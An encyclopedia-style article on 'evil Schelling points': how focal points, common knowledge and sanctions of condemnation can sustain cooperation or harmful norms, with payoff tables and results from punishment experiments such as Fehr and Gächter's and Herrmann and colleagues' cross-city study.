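# The evil Schelling point: how shared norms of condemnation sustain or distort cooperation

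## Coordination games, focal points and common knowledge

A focal point, or Schelling point, is an outcome that people converge on without any agreement, because it stands out and each of them expects the others to notice it. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and social scientists have since used it to explain meeting places, ceasefire lines, property rights and much of morality. Most textbook examples are harmless, but a group can also settle on a practice that harms its own members, an innocent person to blame, or a public opinion that few members hold in private. Such an outcome can last a long time because others punish anyone who departs from it alone. "Evil Schelling point" is an informal name for these cases. The punishment usually begins with condemnation, a public judgment that an act is wrong, which invites others to side against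 whoever did it. Condemnation also helps keep people honest and make them keep their promises, so a group that gave it up to end the bad cases would lose those benefits too.

The ideas underneath come from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide.

### Four games

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values that result. In the tables below, the row player's payoff comes first.

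Two people want to meet at one of two railway stations in London but cannot contact each other. This is a pure coordination game because they do not disagree about where to meet and only need to choose the same station. Janssen (1997), in *Focal Points*, takes the example from the philosopher David Gauthier and gives the payoffs as follows.

| | Marylebone | St Pancras |
|---|---|---|
| **Marylebone** | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
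| **St Pancras** | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is an outcome from which nobody gains by changing their own action alone. Meeting at Marylebone and meeting at St Pancras are both equilibria. If one player is going to St Pancras, the other gets 5 by going there too and 0 by going to Marylebone. In a third equilibrium, each player tosses a coin to choose a station. Either station then yields 2.5 on average, so neither player can do better by choosing without the coin.

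The battle of the sexes is a coordination game in which the players disagree about which outcome is best. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) describes a version in which a wife and husband must meet for dinner without talking first. Both would rather eat together than alone, but the wife prefers pizza and the husband curry. The table below shows their payoffs, with 6 for eating one's own favourite together and 5 for eating the other's favourite together.

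| | Husband: pizza | Husband: curry |
|---|---|---|
| **Wife: pizza** | 6, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Wife: curry** | 0, 0 | 5, 6 |

Both shared dinners are equilibria. If a husband expects his wife to be at the pizza place, he does best to go there too, for a payoff of 5, even if he would rather they both ate elsewhere.

The stag hunt gets its name from a story about hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Myerson (2009) recasts it as a meeting between two people who can each be friendly or aggressive.

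| | Friendly | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Friendly** | 50, 50 | 0, 40 |
| **Aggressive** | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

Here too there are two matched equilibria, and both players prefer the same one. Mutual friendliness is payoff-dominant, meaning that it leaves no player worse off than the other equilibrium would and at least one better off (here, both). But friendliness is risky. If a player thinks the other will be friendly with probability *p*, friendliness yields 50*p* on average and aggression yields 40*p* + 20(1 − *p*), which is 20 + 20*p*. Friendliness is the better choice only if *p* is above 2/3. A player with no idea what to expect, who set *p* at one half, would expect 25 from friendliness and 30 from aggression, and so would attack. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, that makes mutual aggression the risk-dominant equilibrium, meaning that its action is the best reply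 to a partner who is equally likely to do either thing.

Raise the reward for attacking a friendly partner from 40 to 60, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

| | Friendly | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Friendly** | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| **Aggressive** | 60, 0 | 20, 20 |

Aggression now gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, 60 rather than 50 if the other is friendly and 20 rather than 0 if the other is aggressive. Mutual aggression is the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual friendliness. The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma are easy to confuse in practice, but they call for different remedies. Once people in a stag hunt trust each other, they will keep cooperating without further help. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, trust just makes a partner easier to exploit, so cooperation requires a change in the payoffs. For example, a sanction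 of more than 10 on anyone who exploits a friendly partner turns the last table back into a stag hunt.

### Why the payoffs leave the choice open

Myerson gives a good reason for predicting equilibria. If everyone believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would want to deviate from it, so the shared belief would undermine itself. This argument settles what rational players will do when a game has only one equilibrium, but when there are several, it is consistent with all of them and gives no reason to pick one.

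Some economists have proposed that the theory should never predict an equilibrium when another one is better for everybody. Myerson objects that this rule would leave the theory unable to account for what he calls "social pathologies". He imagines two islands whose inhabitants meet in pairs every day and play the stag hunt above. On one island people expect friendliness and earn 50 each; on the other they expect aggression and earn 20. The two groups have the same tastes and resources and are equally rational. But a person on the poor island who acted friendly would earn 0 instead of 20. The poor island can do better only if everybody's expectations change, and Myerson thinks this requires someone the islanders accept as a leader.

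The most ambitious attempt at a general rule was a 1988 book by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who looked for one natural equilibrium in every game using the payoffs alone. Such a rule can't choose between the two London stations, because swapping their names leaves the payoff table unchanged. The only equilibrium that treats the stations alike is the one in which each traveller tosses a coin, and the travellers then miss each other half the time, far more often than real people do.

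### Salience, and the first experiments

Schelling's answer was to restore the details that theorists had left out, such as names, landmarks and precedents. These need not affect anyone's payoff, but they make some outcomes more conspicuous, or salient, than others. When people need to match each other's choices, anything that draws their attention to one equilibrium can lead them to expect it, which gives them a reason to play it.

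Schelling tested this informally by putting several puzzles to what he called "an unscientific sample of respondents". In one, according to the American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017), he asked students where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York if they had no way to communicate. Many said the clock at Grand Central Station at noon. Janssen reports another, in which people had to write down the same positive whole number as their partner, and two-fifths chose 1. When people only had to write down a number, with nobody to match, the answers varied widely.

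Schelling thought people reached these answers by using imagination to find possible clues and logic to pick out the usable ones. Hardly anyone's favourite number is 1, but "the smallest" is a usable clue because it describes exactly one number, whereas "a lucky one" describes several. Clues can also be very local, so New Yorkers who never take a train from Grand Central might well go somewhere else. Schelling compared working out a focal point by analysis to using a computer to find out whether a joke is funny.

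Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden ran the first controlled tests of focal points in the early 1990s. They asked people to name such things as a year, a city in England and a car manufacturer. Participants who could give any answer they liked often put down their year of birth or their home town. When participants were paid for matching an anonymous partner, most wrote 1990, the current year, and London. The experimenters measured coordination with an index, the probability that two participants drawn at random give the same answer. Janssen gives the index for the paid questions as 0.80 for car manufacturers, 0.79 for mountains and 0.51 for years. (An index of 0.51 means roughly that seven people in ten agree and the others scatter.) The index was much lower when people had no incentive to match.

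This rules out the simplest explanation, which Mehta and colleagues called primary salience, that people say the first thing that comes to mind and happen to have similar minds. Two explanations remain. People may be guessing what will come to their partner's mind (secondary salience), or looking for a rule that would single out one answer if both followed it (Schelling salience).

The three researchers also worried that any answer can be called salient after the event, so they proposed three selection rules and tested them on ten further games. The rules made a prediction in eight games, and the predicted answer was the most common in seven of them. However, participants matched almost as often in the other two games, so they evidently had ways of finding a focal point that the researchers had not thought of.

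### When the players want different things

The participants in those experiments had no conflicting interests, but Schelling expected focal points to work when interests partly conflict too. In his example, two army commanders who would both rather halt than fight stop at a river because it is the obvious place. The river may leave one of them with much less land, but that commander has to accept it because both sides expect the line to be there.

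Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested how much disagreement a focal point can bear. As the instructions in the paper's *Web Appendix* show, each student in a class circled X or Y, knowing that an anonymous classmate was doing the same and that a mismatch paid nothing. In the baseline a match on either letter paid both players $5. In the other versions one letter paid slightly more to one player and the other letter paid slightly more to the other, which makes the game a battle of the sexes. Isoni and colleagues summarise the results:

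| Payoffs for a match | Share choosing X | Expected rate of matching |
|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

A ten-cent difference in payoffs was enough to make the focal point ineffective. In all three games with unequal payoffs, players matched less than half the time, so they would have done better by tossing coins. The reasons for failure differed. At $5.10, the players who stood to gain from X chose it less often than the players who did not, as if each were giving way to the other. At $6 and $10, most players went for their own larger payoff, which also causes a mismatch when both players do it.

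Later experiments gave Schelling more support than the earlier results, which alone would suggest that focal points matter only where nobody has a stake and that a harmful one could hardly last. In a 2013 series, two players sat at opposite sides of an on-screen table with two discs on it, each worth money, and separately claimed what they wanted. If both claimed the same disc, neither got anything. In some games each disc lay near one player's base; in others the layout favoured nobody. The position of the discs had no effect on the rules. The figures below, reported by Isoni and colleagues, are the share of the available money that players could expect to take home.

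| Values of the two discs | Each disc near one player | Neutral layout |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

The rule "take the one nearer to you" still helped players match when their interests conflicted modestly, but it helped less as the conflict grew, and at the greatest conflict its effect was too small to distinguish from chance. A follow-up separated the effect of unequal payoffs from that of conflicting interests. In this game, the same player earned more wherever the two matched, so they had no conflict over where to match. Players matched more easily than in the battle of the sexes, even when the payoffs were split 17 to 4. People seem to accept inequality more readily than giving up the outcome they wanted.

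Singling out a player worked better than singling out an action. Russell Cooper and colleagues (1993) had pairs play a battle of the sexes in which coordinating earned one player 600 points and the other 200. Pairs reached the first player's preferred outcome 19% of the time in the plain game, 62% when the first player chose earlier but the second could not see the choice, and 96% when the first player could send a non-binding message about what they intended to do. Condemnation is also an announcement, and part of its force may likewise come from having a recognised speaker, though the speaker in Cooper's game was only proposing an outcome and had no one to accuse.

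Talk doesn't always help people coordinate. *The Prototypical Negotiation Game* describes two friends bargaining over where to meet, each expecting the other to lie about their location to get a more convenient midpoint. Neither believes the other, so they fall back on meeting at the Empire State Building at noon. But when people can make and answer real offers, arbitrary cues have much less influence. In a 2014 version of the disc experiment with 90 seconds of open bargaining, players cared first about claiming all the available money and then about splitting it equally. The layout mostly affected who got the larger share when an equal split was impossible.

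### Two theories of how people do it

Crawford and colleagues explained their results by levels of reasoning, or "level-k". The theory starts with a hypothetical player who ignores the partner's likely choice and leans towards the larger payoff for themselves, or towards the conspicuous label if the payoffs are equal. A level-1 player gives the best reply to that player, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on for a few steps. With equal payoffs, every level favours the label. With unequal payoffs, the choice depends on the size of the difference. Suppose a level-1 player expects the partner to choose the partner's own favourite 53% of the time. In the $5.10 game, the player gives way, because that earns an average of 0.53 × $5, or $2.65, while insisting earns 0.47 × $5.10, or $2.40. In the $6 game, insisting earns 0.47 × $6, or $2.82, so the player insists. The 53% is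 only an illustration, but any figure from about 50.5% to 54.5% produces the same switch. The data show this switch too, and it is hard to see what else would predict it.

On this theory, labels only break ties, so they should stop mattering as soon as payoffs differ at all. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) consider that too extreme, and the discs worth 6 and 5 are an obvious counterexample.

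The rival theory is team reasoning. A team reasoner asks which rule would be best for the pair if both followed it, then does their own part, rather than trying to predict what the partner will do. This explains pure coordination well, because picking the option that stands out plainly beats picking at random. It also explains why people choose an equilibrium that is better for both. It does badly on the ten-cent game, because $5 for one player and $5.10 for the other is far better for the pair than nothing, so team reasoners should have kept circling X.

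Team reasoning also needs an account of which rules come to mind. Gauthier had argued that the London travellers choose between seeking the salient station and ignoring salience, and that seeking it is better for both. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that they could equally well both seek the *non*-salient station, which leaves them with the same problem. Michael Bacharach's solution, as Janssen presents it, weighs how rare a feature is against how likely people are to notice it. In one example, there are ten wooden blocks, two yellow and eight red, and one of the red ones has a wavy grain. Everybody sees the colours, but a player notices the grain only with probability *v*. Choosing the wavy block succeeds if the partner has noticed it too, which happens with probability *v*. If both choose yellow, they match half the time, because they can't tell the two yellow blocks apart. A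 player who has seen the grain should therefore choose the wavy block when *v* is above one half, and yellow otherwise. Janssen points out that unless one can measure *v* separately from the choices, the theory can accommodate almost any result.

As of 2020, Isoni and colleagues thought the two theories were compatible, with people reasoning as a team in some games and about each other in others. Experiments had given conflicting results on which comes more naturally. The difference is relevant to harmful focal points because people who reason about each other will stay at a bad equilibrium as long as they expect the others to stay, whereas people who reason as a team could leave together once they noticed a better one.

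### Common knowledge

Coordination depends on what people know about one another. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. This is a stronger condition than everyone knowing it. Suppose ten employees each privately know that their manager steals. Any of them who speaks up may be alone in doing so. If someone says it aloud in a meeting of all ten, each learns that the other nine know, and that they know this about each other, even though nobody learns anything new about the manager.

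*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, a 2026 essay, uses a meeting in Paris to show the difference common knowledge makes. In one version, you have lost your phone and cannot tell whether your friend has sent directions, or thinks you received them. In the other, the network is down across the city, and you both know this and know that the other knows it. The Eiffel Tower at noon is the natural guess in both versions, but you can be fairly sure your friend is guessing too only in the second. The essay also argues that coordinating this way can be easier for larger groups. If getting to the meeting place takes effort, people go only when they expect enough others to be there. More potential participants make the most common guess more predictable, so more people go, which further reduces the risk of going. The argument applies only when one option is clearly ahead to begin with,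 and it rests on a thought experiment, not measured results. It is plausible for meeting places, and it would apply equally to a crowd deciding whom to blame.

No one can keep track of endless levels of knowing what others know, so in practice people rely on public events, which everyone can see everyone else seeing. Myerson uses this to explain how a handshake or a signature can transfer a house. The house itself doesn't change, but after a commonly witnessed signal, people expect a different person to claim it and the rest to defer.

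### Conventions and social norms

The philosopher David Lewis used these ideas to explain convention in 1969. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity in how people handle a recurring coordination problem. Nearly everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform provided the others do. Another regularity would have worked as well, and all of this is common knowledge. The standard example is driving on the right, which hardly needs enforcement because anyone who drives on the left alone endangers themselves.

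Social norms are different, at least on the account Cristina Bicchieri developed in 2006, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out. People follow a social norm when they expect others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and believe that others think it ought to be followed (a normative expectation). The normative expectation matters because norms often govern situations like the prisoner's dilemma, where a person would gain by breaking the rule even if everybody else kept it, so the prospect of disapproval has to outweigh that gain.

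A normative expectation is a belief about other people's beliefs, and it can differ from what one personally thinks is right. When the two differ, the expectation often has more influence on conduct. The encyclopedia cites a 1969 study by Lyle Warner and Melvin DeFleur, in which the main influence on whether people discriminated was their belief about what society said they should do, with their own opinion mattering less.

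The political scientist Gerry Mackie, who analysed Chinese footbinding as a convention in 1996, is among those who reject a sharp line between conventions and norms. Footbinding shows why, because it had features of both. A family that stopped alone damaged its daughter's chances of marriage, which makes the practice look like a convention, something people did because others did it. But people also thought unbound feet improper, which makes it look like a norm. A reformer may therefore have to deal with both kinds of support for a single practice.

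A rule can persist even when it badly harms the group that follows it. Bicchieri points to corruption, which can bring a society close to collapse and still continue.

### The evil Schelling point

An evil Schelling point is a focal point that harms many of those bound by it, or a targeted few, and that lasts because others punish anyone who departs from it alone. The phrase is informal and is not an established term in game theory. Myerson's "social pathologies" is the closest scholarly expression, but it is slightly broader because it doesn't require people to punish someone for breaking a rule. On Myerson's poor island, a friendly stranger gets hurt by approaching an aggressive one, though nobody sets out to punish the friendly stranger. An unequal outcome is also not enough to meet the definition used here. The commander who gets the worse side of the river has a grievance, but may still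 be better off than in a battle.

An evil Schelling point takes three forms. One is a practice, such as footbinding, that people keep up even though it harms them or their children. Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) produced a small version in the laboratory. They altered a standard game in which players contribute to a common fund so that every contribution lost money for both the contributor and the group. When players could punish one another, they found, punishment encouraged people to contribute anyway.

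A group can also converge on the wrong target. Bystanders to an accusation often care more about ending up on the same side as everyone else than about who is right, so they are playing something close to a pure coordination game in which the options are people's names. The person whose name stands out may have done nothing. Condemning that person harms them greatly and most of the group very little, and anyone who defends them risks becoming the next target.

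The remaining form is a false public position, a view that people profess and defend although most of them privately reject it. *From Peer Pressure to Biased Norms* uses a formal model, in which people have different private tastes and feel pressure from those they meet, to study when the resulting norm can misrepresent what the society prefers. Misjudging what others think can help create the conditions for a false public position. In a 1972 survey described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but on average they estimated that half of other landlords would refuse.

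## How condemnation makes cooperation stable

Condemnation changes behaviour by attaching a sanction to it, such as a lost friend, a lost customer or a fine. If the sanction is large enough, people who would otherwise cheat each other can settle into stable cooperation. Sanctions can sustain a useless or harmful norm in the same way.

### The sanction inequality

Suppose two people in a prisoner's dilemma get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Now suppose that anyone who defects against a cooperator suffers a sanction that lowers their payoff by *s*.

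| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 − *s* |
| **Defect** | 5 − *s*, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player facing a cooperator gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − *s* by defecting, so cooperation is the better reply when *s* > 2. The 2 is the extra payoff from cheating somebody who cooperates, and a sanction smaller than that leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. A larger sanction turns it into a stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection remains one too, because a player facing a defector still gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating.

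In a stag hunt, a player's best choice depends on how likely they think their partner is to cooperate. If that probability is *p*, cooperating yields 3*p* on average and defecting yields (5 − *s*)*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 + (4 − *s*)*p*. Cooperating is better when *p* > 1/(*s* − 1).

| Sanction | How likely the partner must be to cooperate |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | more than 67% |
| 3 | more than 50% |
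| 4 | more than 33% |
| 6 | more than 20% |

When the sanction *s* is above 3, cooperation is risk-dominant, so even a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect should cooperate. Raising the sanction from 2.5 to 4 makes no difference to a pair who already trust each other, but it lets strangers start cooperating with much less trust.

Mutual defection stays an equilibrium however large *s* gets, because the sanction never falls on someone who defects against another defector. A sanction above 2 on every defector would make cooperation the best choice whatever the partner did, but it is hard to see who would impose it where nearly everyone already defects.

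The sanction deters less when some cheating goes undetected. If a cheater suffers it only with probability *q*, the average penalty is *qs*, and the condition becomes *qs* > 2. A sanction of 4 then works only if more than half of the cheating is detected.

A large sanction can also consist of many small ones. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, the economists Fehr and Gächter (2000) cite the British miners' strike of 1984. Mining communities boycotted cinemas and shops to isolate strike-breakers, expelled them from football teams, bands and choirs, and made them sing on their own in chapel. Each of these acts required little sacrifice from any one striker.

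### Second-order free riding

In practice, somebody has to impose the sanction, which takes time and may start a quarrel. Suppose that punishing a cheat lowers the punisher's payoff by 1 and, by deterring further cheating, raises the payoff of each of ten group members by 0.5. The group gains 5 in total, but the punisher loses 1 and gains only 0.5. Each member does best to follow the norm and leave the punishing to others, which is called second-order free riding. If everybody does this, the sanction *s* falls to zero and cooperation breaks down.

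According to *Why People Punish Defectors* (Henrich and Boyd, 2001), punishment whose private benefits outweigh its burden on the punisher may spread at first, but it can't become more than modestly common, because cooperators who never punish enjoy the same benefits without that burden.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed in 1986 that groups also punish people who fail to punish, a rule he named a metanorm. In his computer simulation, each of twenty agents had a level of boldness, which set how readily it cheated, and a level of vengefulness, which set how often it punished the cheating it saw. Cheating gave an agent 3 points and took 1 from every other agent. Punishment took 9 from the cheat and 2 from the punisher, and agents with higher scores left more copies of themselves in the next generation. When agents could punish only cheats, vengefulness tended to die out because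 an agent kept 2 points each time it let a cheat off, and boldness could then return. When agents could also take 9 points from anyone who saw cheating and let it pass, cheating stayed rare in every run. Punishing a cheat was then better on average than letting it off if the chance of a penalty for leniency was above 2/9, or about 22%.

One objection is that somebody must then punish those who tolerate leniency, and so on without end. Axelrod's agents avoided this problem because a single level of vengefulness determined how readily each one punished both defectors and those who let defectors off. Running his simulation for longer, or slightly changing some of its parameters, can reverse the result. *The evolution of metanorms*, a later replication, generally supported the original result and found no need to link the two kinds of punishment. The simulations show that a metanorm can sustain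 a norm, but they don't measure how often real groups have metanorms.

Henrich and Boyd have a different answer to the regress. If nearly everyone cooperates, there are few cheats to punish, and if nearly everyone punishes those few, there are hardly any people to punish for being lenient. Each further level of punishment takes less effort to maintain because it is needed less often. At some level, people gain so little by not punishing that a slight tendency to copy the majority outweighs the gain, and punishment at that level then supports all the levels below.

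Reputation can let people punish shirkers at no loss to themselves. In 2004 Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd modelled a group whose members contribute to a joint project and later help one another when in need. Refusing to help someone who shirked punishes the shirker and saves the refuser the effort of helping, so a soft-hearted member gains nothing by being lenient. This works only if people know who shirked and can tell a justified refusal from ordinary meanness. Punishing can also earn someone a reputation for being trustworthy, which offsets what they lose by punishing. Ostracism works in a similar way. Fehr and Gächter cite a 1989 model by David Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen in which purely selfish players who can ostracise non-cooperators keep cooperating in every round except the last.

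The remaining proposal is that people punish only when enough others will join them. In earlier models, punishers acted alone and unconditionally, so the first few lost heavily and died out. In the model from *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010), group members first make a small sacrifice to signal that they are willing to punish. They punish only if enough others have signalled too, and the total burden of punishing a free rider falls as more people join in. A would-be punisher with too few allies loses only what it took to signal, so punishment can spread even when punishers are rare at first. Condemnation fits the signalling stage well, since a public accusation is a fairly easy way to find out who else is prepared to act.

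But defectors can also band together to punish cooperators. The title of a 2014 book chapter from the psychologist David Rand's laboratory states its finding: *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators*. The 2010 result therefore depends on the assumption that defectors don't punish cooperators, which experiments with people have shown is often false.

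Punishment can also get started if people are free to stay out of the joint project. Boyd and Mathew (2007), in *A Narrow Road to Cooperation*, discuss a model by Christoph Hauert and colleagues that adds loners, who work alone and neither contribute to the project nor share in its proceeds. Without loners, punishers can eventually take over a population of defectors, but this may take so long that most of the time there is neither punishment nor cooperation. Loners speed this up because they do better than defectors who have nobody left to exploit. Once loners are common, a few contributors can profit by working together, and punishers can then become established among them. This process cannot occur in groups that people cannot leave.

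### "Or anything else"

*Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) showed that solving the problem of who punishes creates another problem, because the same solution can sustain behaviour that does the group no good. Boyd and Richerson studied "moralistic" strategies, whose followers cooperate, punish anyone who does not, and punish anyone who fails to punish. If the punishment is severe enough, no one in a population of such people gains by behaving differently, so the population is stable. This argument doesn't depend on cooperation benefiting the group, so it applies equally to any other behaviour that disadvantages the individual.

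Suppose that performing a harmful act makes a member of a group lose *c*, and refusing brings a sanction of *s*. If everyone else performs the act and *s* > *c*, nobody has a reason to refuse. With *c* = 2 and *s* = 3, everyone loses 2 for no benefit, but anyone who refused alone would lose 3.

The condition does not depend on how much the act harms other people. If, in a group of ten, each member's act also harms every other member by 1, then everyone loses 11 when all comply, 2 from their own act and 9 from the acts of the others. A member who refuses still loses the 9, plus 3 from the sanction, for a total of 12, so a sanction of 3 is enough to sustain the practice.

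The threat also takes little to maintain. Suppose a member who punishes a refuser loses 1, while a member who lets one off is sanctioned and loses 3. Members will then punish if they have to, but as long as nobody refuses, nobody incurs either loss. An outsider would see complete compliance and no punishment, and could easily conclude that people approved of the practice.

Useful norms may still be more likely than harmful ones. People have reasons to propose and defend rules that benefit them, and Henrich and Boyd think that groups with cooperative norms may prosper and spread at the expense of others. But that process is probably slow, and it does little to protect a small number of people targeted by a norm, because their suffering may hardly affect how well the group does. In Abbink and colleagues' experiment, participants punished one another into paying into a fund that lost money,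 and there was no rival group to overtake them.

### Punishment in the laboratory

All of these models depend on people being willing to punish. Fehr and Gächter tested whether people would in 1996, with 112 students at the University of Zurich playing a public-goods game, which is a prisoner's dilemma for a group. In every period, each of four players received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a joint project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so it returned 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the person who gave it. The players ended up with 20 tokens each if they all kept everything, and 32 each if they all contributed everything. If one player kept everything while the other three contributed everything, the free rider got 44 and the others got 24 each.

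In half of the periods, the players then saw what each of the others had contributed and could assign each of them up to ten punishment points. Each point removed a tenth of the target's earnings for the period. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three cost 4 and ten cost 30. Three points were enough to cut a lone free rider's earnings from 44 tokens to 30.8, less than the 32 that player would have earned by contributing everything. The three contributors could impose this penalty for a total of 3 tokens by assigning one point each.

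Purely selfish players would not pay even that, and they would expect nobody else to, so standard theory predicted no punishment and no contributions. Some students, the "partners", stayed in the same group for ten periods. The experimenters randomly regrouped the others, the "strangers", after each period. Even partners could not build a personal reputation, because the screen listed the other members in a different order each period. The table shows average contributions out of 20.

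| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **Strangers, all periods** | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| **Strangers, last period** | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| **Partners, all periods** | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| **Partners, last period** | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible and dropped as soon as it ended. Players mostly punished those who gave less than the rest. In the longer working paper from 1999, Fehr and Gächter report that a partner who contributed 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, which wiped out about two-thirds of that period's earnings.

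In the last period with punishment, 82.5% of partners contributed all 20 tokens. Strangers never settled on a common amount, and their most frequent contribution, 15 tokens, made up only 14% of choices. The threat of punishment raised contributions in both treatments, but only partners could learn from a shared history what the others expected, and they converged on the most conspicuous number.

Second-order free riding was less of an obstacle than theory suggests, at least at these prices. Later work found that people who contribute only under threat punish other free riders about as often as willing contributors do.

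### Antisocial punishment

The Zurich students rarely punished generous players. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) found in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* that this was not typical, though researchers had treated it as such for some years. They ran almost the same game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten periods without punishment and ten with it. Each token spent on punishment took 3 from the target, and nobody learned who had punished them. The researchers defined antisocial punishment as punishing someone who had contributed at least as much as the punisher. These are average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in eight of the cities.

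| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The option to punish raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them, and made no significant difference in the other five. It also widened the gap in average contributions between the most and least cooperative cities from 6.6 tokens to 12.3.

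The cities differed little in how harshly students punished free riders but a great deal in how harshly they punished contributors. In some cities, students punished people who had given as much as they had, or more, just as harshly as people who had given less. This antisocial punishment was lowest in Boston and highest in Muscat. Across the 16 cities, average contributions tended to be lower where there was more of it (rank correlation −0.90).

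Revenge probably explains much of the antisocial punishment. Players couldn't see who had punished them, but they could guess it was a high contributor. With all the cities pooled, players who received more punishment in one period handed out more antisocial punishment in the next. When the cities were analysed separately, the effect was clear in seven and weak or absent in the rest, so revenge is unlikely to be the only motive. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that some players may resent people whose generosity makes them look bad, and that others may punish anyone who departs from what the group does, whether by giving more or less. Boyd and Richerson's result depends on this last motive, because people who punish all departures will enforce whatever the group happens to be doing.

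Antisocial punishment was harsher in cities whose countries had a weak rule of law, and in those where survey respondents were more willing to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. These results suggest that informal punishment works best where formal institutions already work, whereas many scholars had argued that it fills in where courts and police fail. But a comparison of 16 groups of students cannot establish what causes what. In the cities where contributors were later punished most, students already contributed less in the first period, before any punishment had taken place. They may have expected the punishment, or low trust may have caused both the low contributions and the punishment.

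### Whether punishment leaves a group better off

Punishment can raise a group's contributions and still leave it poorer, because both the punisher and the target lose earnings. The largest test so far, *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025), recruited 7,100 people online. The researchers varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, the number of rounds, the price of punishing and whether players could chat. This gave 360 conditions, in pairs that differed only in whether players could punish. Each group's earnings were scored on a scale where 0 was what the group would earn if everyone kept everything and 1 was what it would earn if everyone contributed everything, with no spending on punishment.

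In the first wave of games, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had but lowered the earnings score from 0.71 to 0.63. In a second, preregistered wave, contributions rose by a similar amount and earnings fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop just short of statistical significance. The effect on earnings varied widely across the 20 second-wave pairs. Punishment cut the score from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst pair and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best. The extremes of 20 estimates will overstate the true range, but the variation was greater than chance would produce. A statistical model fitted to the first wave explained about half of the differences in earnings among the second-wave games with punishment.

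Whether players could chat was the most important feature for predicting the outcome. When the researchers scrambled this information, the model's prediction error rose by 60%, more than three times as much as for any other feature. Longer games made punishment more worthwhile only if players could talk. How much damage a punisher could do for a given cost, which earlier researchers had studied at length, hardly helped to predict the outcome. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that talking lets a group agree on what it expects and whom to punish, so that less punishment is arbitrary or vengeful, though they did not test this directly. If they are right, what people say when they condemn someone may help a group more than how severely they punish.

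The team asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to forecast the second wave. Each group's average forecast was barely better than guessing the same middling figure every time, and none of the 553 people predicted more accurately than the model. This is a reason to distrust anyone who is sure that more punishment will help a particular group, including people who cite the Zurich results. The model applies only to games of this kind. The study appeared in *Science* in April 2026. In MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the study's leaders, warned of "a large gap" between such games and real settings like vaccination or recycling.

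### Punishment outside the laboratory

Some researchers doubt that people outside experiments ever punish others at a loss to themselves. In *Reciprocity, weak or strong?*, the philosopher Guala (2012) argued that there was no evidence of such punishment enforcing cooperation in the small egalitarian societies that anthropologists study. He added that historians have found that real communities usually solve cooperation problems through institutions that coordinate punishment, reduce the burden on punishers and give people longer to benefit from cooperating. Fieldworkers have reported cases consistent with this view. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, a man who committed two murders was publicly whipped only after the second, by a community that was not his own. People there more often respond to a bad partner by walking away.

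Critics replied that ethnographies do describe people accepting a personal loss to discipline defectors, and that behaviour in the games predicts cooperation in the field. Willingness to punish is also not confined to students. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* reports experiments with 1,762 adults in 15 populations. Every population showed some costly punishment of unequal behaviour, though the amount varied widely. But these people were playing a game in which a researcher had given them the option to punish. The results are evidence of what people are willing to do, whereas Guala's claim was about what sustains cooperation when no researcher is present.

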